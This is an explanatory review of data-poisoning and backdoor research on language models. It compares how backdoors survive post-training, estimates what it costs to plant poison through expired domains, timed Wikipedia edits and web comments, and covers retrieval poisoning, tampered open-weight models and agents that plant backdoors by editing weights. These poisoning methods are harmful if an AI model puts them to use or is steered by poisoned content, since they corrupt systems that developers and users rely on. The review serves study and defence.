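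The 20.8% is hard to reconcile with the claim that larger models are more vulnerable. The same number of poisoned documents produced 0.8% in a model more than twice the size, trained on 2.5 times as much text. The 20.8% is also higher than the 4.0% average for the 1.7-billion-parameter model when it trained on ten times as many poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens. The extra clean text may have diluted the poison, or the 20.8% may have been due to chance. One run per setting is too few to tell which.

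### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The results so far come from documents that state a rule connecting the trigger to the command. The researchers also tried documents that demonstrate the behaviour in sample conversations, as Zhang and colleagues had done, but these worked much less well. In the largest model with the ordinary trigger, demonstrations succeeded at least once in 32 attempts for 3.2% of prompts, compared with 92.7% for stated rules. In single attempts, the rates were 0.1% and 50.9%. With the rare trigger, the success rate for demonstrations never exceeded 1% at any model size or stage.

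The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a habit, which clean conversations then overwrite. They suggest that a stated rule teaches something closer to a fact, which post-training on tool use never corrects. This is plausible, since *Believe It or Not* also found that models can absorb false claims from documents that treat them as true, but the researchers didn't test the explanation directly. Backdoors taught by demonstration can also persist, since the gibberish backdoor that survived at a poisoning rate of 0.001% came from sample conversations.

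### A brand preference that faded

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relationship between size and survival in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which is mainly about poisoning through public web comments. In a controlled experiment, they pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, mixing in short exchanges that favoured one brand over a rival. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations.

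The researchers measured the preference by checking whether a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points more often poisoned models favoured the attacker's brand than clean models of the same size, at a poison rate of 0.1%.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect remaining |
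|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The larger models lost more of the preference even though they had been trained on more poisoned data. At a fixed poisoning rate, the largest model was trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens, 20 times as many as the smallest.

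At a poison rate of 0.001%, the effect after pretraining grew with model size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. After fine-tuning, it was between 1.5 and 4.2 points, with no steady trend across sizes. The larger models became more biased during pretraining but lost a larger share of that bias during fine-tuning, so they ended up about as biased as the smaller ones.

### Size and susceptibility

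Other evidence suggests that larger models learn harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour. The relationship was statistically significant for answering harmful requests and for political bias. It was in the same direction for a backdoor that inserted insecure code in a particular year, but was not statistically significant.

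In one model family, Google's Gemma 2, the trend was reversed, and larger versions were less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest version may be unusually vulnerable. When they left Gemma 2 out, the relationship between model size and susceptibility became statistically significant for the backdoor as well, except after the first pass through the data.

Bowen and colleagues measured what the models learned from the poison, but did not test how much of it remained after further clean training. They combine their result with *Sleeper Agents* to warn that backdoors may become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. In the brand experiment, backdoors were easier to insert in larger models but no harder to remove.

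A third study of survival found no steady trend in either direction. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, considered an attacker who gives a developer a model that already contains a backdoor. They fine-tuned backdoors into coding agents of three sizes, then trained the agents on clean data. These are single-attempt success rates:

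| Parameters | Before clean training | After clean fine-tuning | After clean reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

### Why the results conflict

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement. The agents had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and the models with the brand preference had up to 1.3 billion, so the ranges overlap. Within the overlap, the agents' backdoor grew stronger with size, while very little of the brand preference remained after fine-tuning.

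Whether a backdoor survives probably depends on the behaviour it plants, because post-training should be best at removing behaviour that its own data contradict. Safety training includes many refusals of harmful requests, which oppose a backdoor that makes the model comply. It is unlikely to include anything about an unusual string or file path. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose backdoor for producing gibberish survived while their backdoor for complying with harmful requests did not.

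But the behaviour can't be the whole explanation. Graf and colleagues took their three brand pairs, and the basis for their measure, from Zhang and colleagues. Yet Zhang and colleagues found a consistent bias after post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters, even though their post-training included DPO, which Graf and colleagues left out.

Some of the conflict may come from what the researchers measured. The agent study reports how strong the backdoor was at the end, while the finding that the brand preference faded compares two stages. Suppose a large model learns a backdoor five times as strongly as a small one, then loses three quarters of it while the small model loses half. The large model has lost a larger share, but its backdoor is still 2.5 times as strong. Counting 32 attempts is a less important difference. It didn't create the agents' upward trend, because the single-attempt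 rates also rise with model size.

In the brand experiment, at a poison rate of 0.1%, the preference after pretraining was about equally strong in models of every size. The larger models therefore didn't start with a stronger preference that could offset their greater losses. The same calculation isn't possible for the agents because their success rates before fine-tuning aren't meaningful.

The same kind of post-training can also affect different backdoors differently. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO deactivated a backdoor that the researchers had planted during fine-tuning, whereas DPO changed the command-line agents' backdoor very little. Both studies took their preference pairs from the same public collection of safety data. The most likely reason for the difference is that these pairs are directly relevant to refusing harmful requests but have little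 to do with running a command.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that seems to have gone. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to send questions to a server the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. But the server returned correct answers, so using it earned more reward than answering unaided. Reinforcement learning with no further poisoning then raised the rate to 40–98% on the training questions and 13–30% on new ones.

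In one of these runs, Qwen3-8B didn't contact the server for the first 144 steps of reinforcement learning, but did so almost every time by step 300. A test during those early steps would have suggested that the backdoor was gone. The same reinforcement learning failed to strengthen the backdoor in a version of the model fine-tuned with a lower poison rate, so the effect depended on the earlier poisoning. The attack also requires the model to have internet access during training. The command-line agents' backdoor offered no such reward, which may be why reinforcement learning left it roughly unchanged.

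The poison also differed in amount and variety. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 exchanges for each brand pair. If each exchange was about 50 tokens long, the largest model was trained on each one roughly 26,000 times at the 0.1% rate. The agents' poison was about 500,000 documents on thousands of topics in many styles. *Believe It or Not* found that varied documents implant a false claim more effectively than repeated ones, so repetition may have made the brand preference easier to remove. Repetition alone wouldn't explain why larger models lost more of the preference, unless they rely more on memorising repeated text.

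The studies also differ on which format of poison works better. In Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, exchanges with labels marking who was speaking left a small preference after fine-tuning, while exchanges without labels left none. The agent study found that ordinary prose worked better than sample conversations. However, the unlabelled exchanges still demonstrated answers to questions, while the agents' documents stated a rule, so the content may matter more than the labels.

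A direct test would plant several behaviours in the same family of models, keep the number of poisoned documents fixed across model sizes, and report single-attempt success after every training stage. It would also need several runs per setting, because the agents' results varied widely. Pretraining at the scale of commercial models is too expensive for most researchers, so Zhang and colleagues propose that developers add harmless backdoors to their own large training runs at different poison rates, then check which ones remain in the finished model.

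## What it costs to get poisoned data into a training set

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers add the poison to the training data themselves. An outsider has to put it somewhere the developer will collect it, and it then has to survive the developer's filters. The chance that planted content ends up in the final training set is its inclusion probability, p. To get n poisoned examples into the training set, an attacker has to plant about

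n / p

of them. If an attacker needs 250 documents and p is 10%, that means planting 2,500. If p is 0.1%, it means planting 250,000.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that hundreds of papers assume an attacker can change the training data but don't examine how. They looked for ways to do it with little money and no inside help, and found two.

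### Buying expired domains

The maintainers of most of the largest image collections publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures from those addresses. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put a different picture at the old address. A developer who downloads the collection after that gets the new picture with the old caption.

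Carlini and colleagues checked ten collections for images on domains that had expired and were for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar collection of 747 million images. For $1,000 each, according to the paper's text, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the ten collections. The paper's own table gives a range of 0.01% to 0.61%, possibly because it uses later prices. These are some of the figures from the table:

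| Collection | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Minimum share for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

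An attacker can usually buy a larger share of an older collection, because more of its domains have expired. But $1,000 buys control of only about 600 images in FaceScrub and about 230,000 in LAION-2B-en. If a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, the attacker gets far more for the money from newer, larger collections. Even a new collection has expired domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to build, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

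The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose images already have captions containing the label they want. Carlini and colleagues tested this by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it. The replaced images were all on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of attempts. In a second test, the attack made an image safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

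The attack affects only developers who download the collection after the attacker buys the domains. To count such downloads, the researchers bought six domains for each collection and recorded the requests, without serving any pictures. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. They found no suspicious domains in LAION-400M and one in Conceptual Captions 3M, which belonged to a reseller that had replaced the pictures with an advertisement.

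The maintainers of six collections have since published a hash for each image, which is a short code computed from the file. Changing the file changes the code, so a developer can discard any image whose hash no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to check hashes to the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they recorded.

Checking each downloaded picture against a hash of the original stops the attack but also discards a lot of harmless data. In 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Most of the rest had probably just been resized or saved in another format. A developer who wants as much data as possible therefore has a reason to leave the check off. Three collections that came out after the first version of the paper included no hashes.

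### Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

Wikipedia doesn't let developers crawl its live pages, so they train on the snapshots of the whole site that it publishes twice a month. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when Wikipedia copied it. Copying the English edition takes nearly a day, but the order is regular enough that Carlini and colleagues could predict when Wikipedia would copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour.

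A malicious edit fails if it comes after Wikipedia has copied the article for its snapshot, or so early that a volunteer reverses it before then. The researchers made no edits. They estimated how quickly volunteers act from 18 months of edit history, in which about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. Allowing for both kinds of failure, they estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in the English snapshot. In 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one.

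Carlini and colleagues describe the 6.5% as the share of Wikipedia's articles that an attacker could poison, but they say that editing limits and bans would probably prevent anyone from reaching it. The figure is more useful as the probability that a single edit ends up in the snapshot. Getting poison into 250 articles would then take about 3,800 edits (250 / 0.065). Volunteers would probably notice so many edits, but by then the snapshot would already contain some of them.

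Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, which they estimate would protect 89.5% of them if the copying took 24 hours. Another option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots.

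### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia is a small part of the training data for most language models. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public training corpus, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf and colleagues therefore estimated how often a comment posted on an ordinary web page would end up in a corpus like Dolma 3. They replaced real comments with their own in copies of Common Crawl pages, then ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters.

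| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filters for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of pages, so the inclusion probability is

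0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

and getting 250 poisoned pages into the corpus takes about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts.

Most of those attempts would be on pages without comments, which an attacker can simply skip. The number of comments they would have to post is only

250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300

which is easy to do with automated tools.

Several things could make this estimate too low. Graf and colleagues counted pages that had comments, but in a separate count of about 373,000 such pages, only 23% let people comment without an account. To avoid harming real websites, they tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common platform, with its default settings. The estimate therefore leaves out spam filters and moderators. If these removed nine out of ten comments before the crawler arrived, the attacker would have to post 63,000. The researchers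 also took their pages from a past crawl, so the estimate assumes that the crawler returns after the attacker posts. They tested only Dolma 3's filters, and commercial developers may use quite different ones.

The filters didn't seem to detect the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference the researchers don't consider significant. They also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier ones had passed, but this didn't significantly improve the results. This is probably because the filters evaluate the whole page, and a short comment makes up little of it.

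Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would be more than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. But to poison that many, an attacker would have to comment on every page in Common Crawl that has comments.

Advertising on other people's websites failed as a way to get text into Common Crawl. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots there. Most slots were empty, because websites load advertisements with code that Common Crawl's software doesn't run. When the researchers used a crawler that does run this code, 76% of the slots filled with content in a separate frame, which doesn't become part of the page's text. A few contained ordinary text, but none of it came from advertisers.

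### Why 250 comments may not be enough

The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. The 250-document figure comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters rather than the number of documents, the attacker needs 420,000 tokens, or 8,400 comments in the final corpus.

| What has to match the original experiment | Comments in the corpus | Comments posted | Pages tried at random |
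|---|---|---|---|
| Number of documents | 250 | 6,300 | 190,000 |
| Amount of poisoned text | 8,400 | 210,000 | 6.2 million |

The right number could fall between these rows or outside them, because Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but not their length. There is some evidence that short documents are less effective. When other researchers planted 250 documents of about 200 tokens each, the finished command-line agents never wrote the attacker's command, though that behaviour was also harder to plant.

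The two studies also used different kinds of poison. The 250 documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger, while the comments were fluent questions and answers that favoured one brand over another. Graf and colleagues measured the effect of the brand preference separately. Their lowest poison rate, 0.001% of tokens, is about 520,000 tokens for their largest model, or 10,400 comments. An attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many into the corpus. After fine-tuning, which removed most of the effect, the model still favoured the attacker's brand 2.3 percentage points more often. Even the estimate of 260,000 comments assumes that the developer trains on everything that passes the filters, but this model trained on only 52 billion tokens.

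Gibberish is easy to plant in a model, but it may be much harder to get into the training data. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this rewriting on several kinds of poison, using pages that had already passed the filters.

| Poison | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Claims that one brand is better | 65.3% |
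| Harmful answers | 70.0% |
| Triggers attached to the harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | 1.0% |

If 1.2% of pages with gibberish survive rewriting, about 21,000 would have to pass the filters for 250 to remain. An attacker could avoid this loss by choosing a trigger and a behaviour that look like ordinary prose, but nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough for such a backdoor. Rewriting doesn't help if the developer also trains on the original pages.

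As simpler defences, Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. Developers would lose some useful text either way, since forums and discussions contain plenty of it.

### Access to post-training data

Attackers may need to poison only a few examples in post-training data. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. The difficulty is getting access to the data, because they come mainly from paid contractors, the developer's own staff and models, users' feedback and public datasets.

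A contractor who writes example answers may already have enough access. If 500 contractors wrote 150,000 examples, or 300 each, one dishonest contractor could supply several times as many poisoned examples as that experiment needed. Whether those examples reached training would depend on how carefully the company reviewed them. Developers publish little about their review process, and there seems to be no public estimate of how likely a contractor's examples are to be included.

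User feedback is open to far more people, since many chatbots let anyone rate an answer. The study *LLM Hypnosis* found that 100 poisoned ratings could have a measurable effect, but those ratings were already in the training data. Outsiders don't know what share of ratings a company uses or how it filters them. An attacker would have to submit about 100,000 ratings to get 100 into training if the company used one in a thousand, but a few hundred would be enough if it used nearly all of them.

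Anyone can publish a fine-tuning dataset, but an attacker still has to persuade a developer to use it. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Testing a public dataset by itself before using it may not be enough, because some of the poison Clarke and colleagues studied worked only when mixed with clean data.

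### Documents that a system looks up

Many AI systems search a collection of documents or the web before answering, then give the model the results along with the user's question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can plant a document for the system to find. People often call this poisoning too, but it isn't training-data poisoning because it doesn't change the model's parameters. The attack works as soon as the system finds the document and stops working once someone removes it.

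A single outdated document can be enough to make a model give a wrong answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which the correct answer to a question had changed, such as medical advice that doctors had withdrawn. They took questions that a model answered correctly by itself and gave it one document with the old answer. This changed 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% of those from a Qwen model without any instruction to trust the document, and 66% and 75% when the models were told to follow it. More capable models aren't necessarily safer, since one outdated document per question overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5.

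These documents were outdated, not malicious, and Ahmed and colleagues distinguish them from documents an attacker has made up. A fabricated document might be less convincing than genuine but outdated advice, or more convincing if the attacker writes it to mislead the model. The researchers also gave the document directly to the model, so the results don't show how hard it is to get a system to find it. A planted document has to rank above genuine ones on the same subject, which may be easier for obscure questions than for popular ones.

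### Publishing a tampered model

An attacker can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters are publicly available), fine-tune a backdoor into it and publish the result, instead of trying to get poisoned data into someone else's training set. The inclusion probability is 100% because the attacker controls all the fine-tuning data, and no later training by the original developer can weaken the backdoor.

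In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear tested how cheaply a model could be poisoned. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes her as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. The test took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026), a Russian news report that links to her thread on X about it. She first fine-tuned a model to write code in a different style, and it kept to that style even when told to switch back. She then used ten training examples to make the model regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The model also did this in response to new kinds of request, and larger models were easier to change than smaller ones.

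Antipov doesn't give the model's name or an attack success rate, so the ten examples aren't directly comparable with the counts from controlled experiments. He calls the result a backdoor but doesn't mention a trigger. If there was no trigger, the model had learned to write vulnerable code in general, which is easier for a user to notice than a triggered backdoor.

Other tests did use a trigger. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher fine-tuned backdoors into five open-weight models with different designs. The models inserted the attacker's code every time they were asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but behaved normally on every other task tested. Antipov also describes a model built by David Kaplan of the company Origin that secretly emailed out users' data when it worked on drug development.

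An attacker may not need any poisoned examples. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports on an experiment in which researchers asked two AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, to plant backdoors in models that read images and text. The agents did no training and instead edited the models' parameters directly, changing as little as 0.0003% of them. Each backdoor cost less than $30, and attack success rates reached 100%.

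Making a tampered model is therefore cheap, and the harder part is getting people to use it. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that a tampered copy has a different hash from the original, so anyone who checks that they have the official release is safe. This is a good defence for people who want the official release, but many want a modified version. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Their hashes all differ from those of the originals, so checking the hash can't show whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

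Researchers disagree about whether users could detect a backdoor by examining a model's parameters. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that no reliable method exists, though it says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. flyingpenguin replies that Anthropic almost perfectly detected models it had backdoored itself from their internal activity. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight models. Removing a backdoor may be harder than detecting it. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adjusting the models' internal activity. Adjustments based on the questions Anthropic had used for detection worked no better than random ones. Adjustments based on the trigger itself worked better,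 but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

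## How research assumptions compare with real attackers

Poisoning a large image collection can cost very little, but confirmed attacks on training data are hard to find. Attacks on finished systems are common, though they rarely resemble those in research papers.

### What attackers do to deployed detectors

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics to get past machine learning systems. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harm, and found no incident that involved gradients or the optimised inputs that evasion researchers study.

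Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in its training data. When the researchers looked closely at a few of the others, they found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

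This sample probably underrepresents sophisticated attacks. It contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The detector would have classified a well-optimised attack page as harmless with high confidence, so nobody would have checked it.

Real systems also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each mixing machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as long series of queries, and few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. The system doesn't respond instantly, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected the result.

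Query counts can also be a poor measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector, the winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their own knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

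They answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Later papers still rely on their evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites them for the claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients to evade an intrusion detector, but it adds no newer observations. It does give good reasons to expect that attackers don't use gradients this way. Outsiders can't see such a detector's parameters and usually can't query it, so blind changes to network traffic are more practical.

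An attacker without gradients can still be strong, as Square Attack showed. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) therefore also considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one.

### What companies fear and what they have seen

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them in sensitive fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, six model stealing and only two evasion with altered inputs. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation had one choice.) Some were thinking of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post offensive messages in 2016.

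Most of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools, though the paper gives two counts. Its introduction says 25 of 28, while its results say 22 of 25, leaving out three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. The interviews measured concern, not how often attacks happened.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four, or 17.3%, said yes, but their descriptions tell a different story:

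| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Even the five reported attacks on machine learning are doubtful. Two of the three evasion cases were image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job applicants spammed a recruitment system. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. The only clear one among the 139 respondents involved insiders, employees of a partner company who felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

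### How much access outsiders get

The later survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues compared the access attackers have in practice with the access papers assume. In 71.6% of cases, outsiders had no access to the training data, and in 6.6% the data were public. A backdoor usually requires access to both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, which only 4.7% of respondents gave outsiders.

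Outsiders may still be able to alter data before a company collects it. About 30% of respondents used no public data, and another 20% took less than a tenth of their training data from public sources. An attacker could alter only part of this public data, since nobody controls all the public sources a company uses. Yet among the papers Grosse and colleagues examined, the attacks in 13 of 16 poisoning papers altered 10–30% of the training data, and those in the other three altered more. The attacks in 20 of 32 backdoor papers also altered 10–30%.

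That criticism applies much less to recent work on language models, where poison rates are often below 0.01%. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by tampering with a model directly, which requires no access to the victim's data. Almost half the respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, so they could receive a tampered one.

The table shows a stranger mismatch, between the number of queries that published attacks needed and the number that respondents allowed. About 19% of respondents didn't answer.

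| Queries | Black-box evasion papers | Extraction papers | Respondents who allowed this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | – | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

Most companies allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would therefore be possible against about 24% of these companies' systems. Cutting it to 100 queries would add only five percentage points, and cutting it below 100 would add more.

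White-box access was rare, with outsiders able to both see the model and submit inputs in only 4.1% of cases. They had the access needed for black-box evasion in 34.6%. The survey dates from 2023 and excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the figures describe companies' own models better than today's public chatbots.

### Incidents that only look like training-data attacks

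Academics had staged some of the "real-world" attacks reviewed in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which drew mainly on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The academics meant no harm, and it isn't clear who would want to carry out those attacks in earnest. The staged attacks prove that a system is vulnerable but are weak evidence of how often criminals exploit it.

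Many recent reports of "poisoning" concern retrieved documents, not training data. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the title, they almost certainly found the page through web search, because 24 hours is far too short for a developer to collect the page, train a model on it and release the model.

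*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide sellers spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers to influence chatbots' answers. According to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, researchers found that 13 words of retrieved text were often enough to make AI agents produce promotional or scam content. Planting text for chatbots to retrieve suits a seller who wants quick results much better than poisoning training data.

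### The groups that set out to corrupt AI systems

Two online groups openly tried to damage AI systems in 2026. The first is the Reddit forum r/poisonai, whose members post absurd claims in the hope that models will repeat them. It began in January and had about 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026).

Its best-known success came in June, when DuckDuckGo's Search Assist told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* traces the story from a joke on the forum to an article on the site WKNA49 and then to the search engine. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo fixed the answer and said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature.

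The evidence suggests that DuckDuckGo's Search Assist took a false story of Trump's death from web pages it retrieved, although the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated explanation, attributes the error to poisoned training data. DuckDuckGo says the feature scans the web and writes a short answer from the pages it finds, with links to one or two of them. The story dated the death to 7 June, and the database dates the incident to 25 June, which leaves 18 days for the story to reach Search Assist's answers.

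AdNews quotes Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, who calls such attacks "pretty effective". The rabies answer supports his claim for search features, but nobody has shown that the forum changed what a model learned in training. Reddit has taken no action against r/poisonai because it considers the posts satire.

The second group, Poison Fountain, does aim at training data. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the project gives website owners links to an endless stream of faulty code. Owners can hide the links in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers collect the code. The group's anonymous members reportedly work for major US AI companies and want to damage AI systems because they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity.

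This is indiscriminate poisoning, so the share of bad data matters more than the number of pages. If a million such pages got into a corpus of a billion documents, they would make up only 0.1% of it, and the model would also train on a great deal of correct code. Developers might also filter the pages out, since a single service generates them all. It is unknown how many pages any company has collected, and no one has publicly linked a flaw in a model to the project.

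Few people seem to be poisoning training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online communities that argue about AI, found that 4.6% of actions against AI involved data poisoning. Far more involved image cloaking, in which people alter their pictures to make them less useful for training. In Poison Fountain's Reddit forum, most participants promoted, discussed or questioned the tool, while its developer maintained it. The attempt to poison training data is well documented, but there is little documentation of its effect.

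### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. It produced about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but the sites have few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, therefore suggested that the articles might be meant for AI models instead.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested the idea in March 2025. It asked ten leading chatbots about each of 15 false claims that the network had spread, in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, about 34% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no information. Seven of the chatbots cited Pravda articles, and 56 answers linked to those articles.

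Those 56 answers, 12% of the total, are good evidence that the chatbots retrieved pages from the network, but they aren't evidence about training. Where an answer repeated a claim without a link, the model might have learned the claim from the Pravda sites or from Russian state media that also made it, or it might have followed the user's wording.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, tested four chatbots and reached a different conclusion. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda network sites, usually to warn that a claim was unverified or disputed. They attribute the references to "data voids", subjects that reliable outlets have barely covered. If the only pages about an obscure claim come from the network, a search will return those pages whether or not anyone designed them for chatbots.

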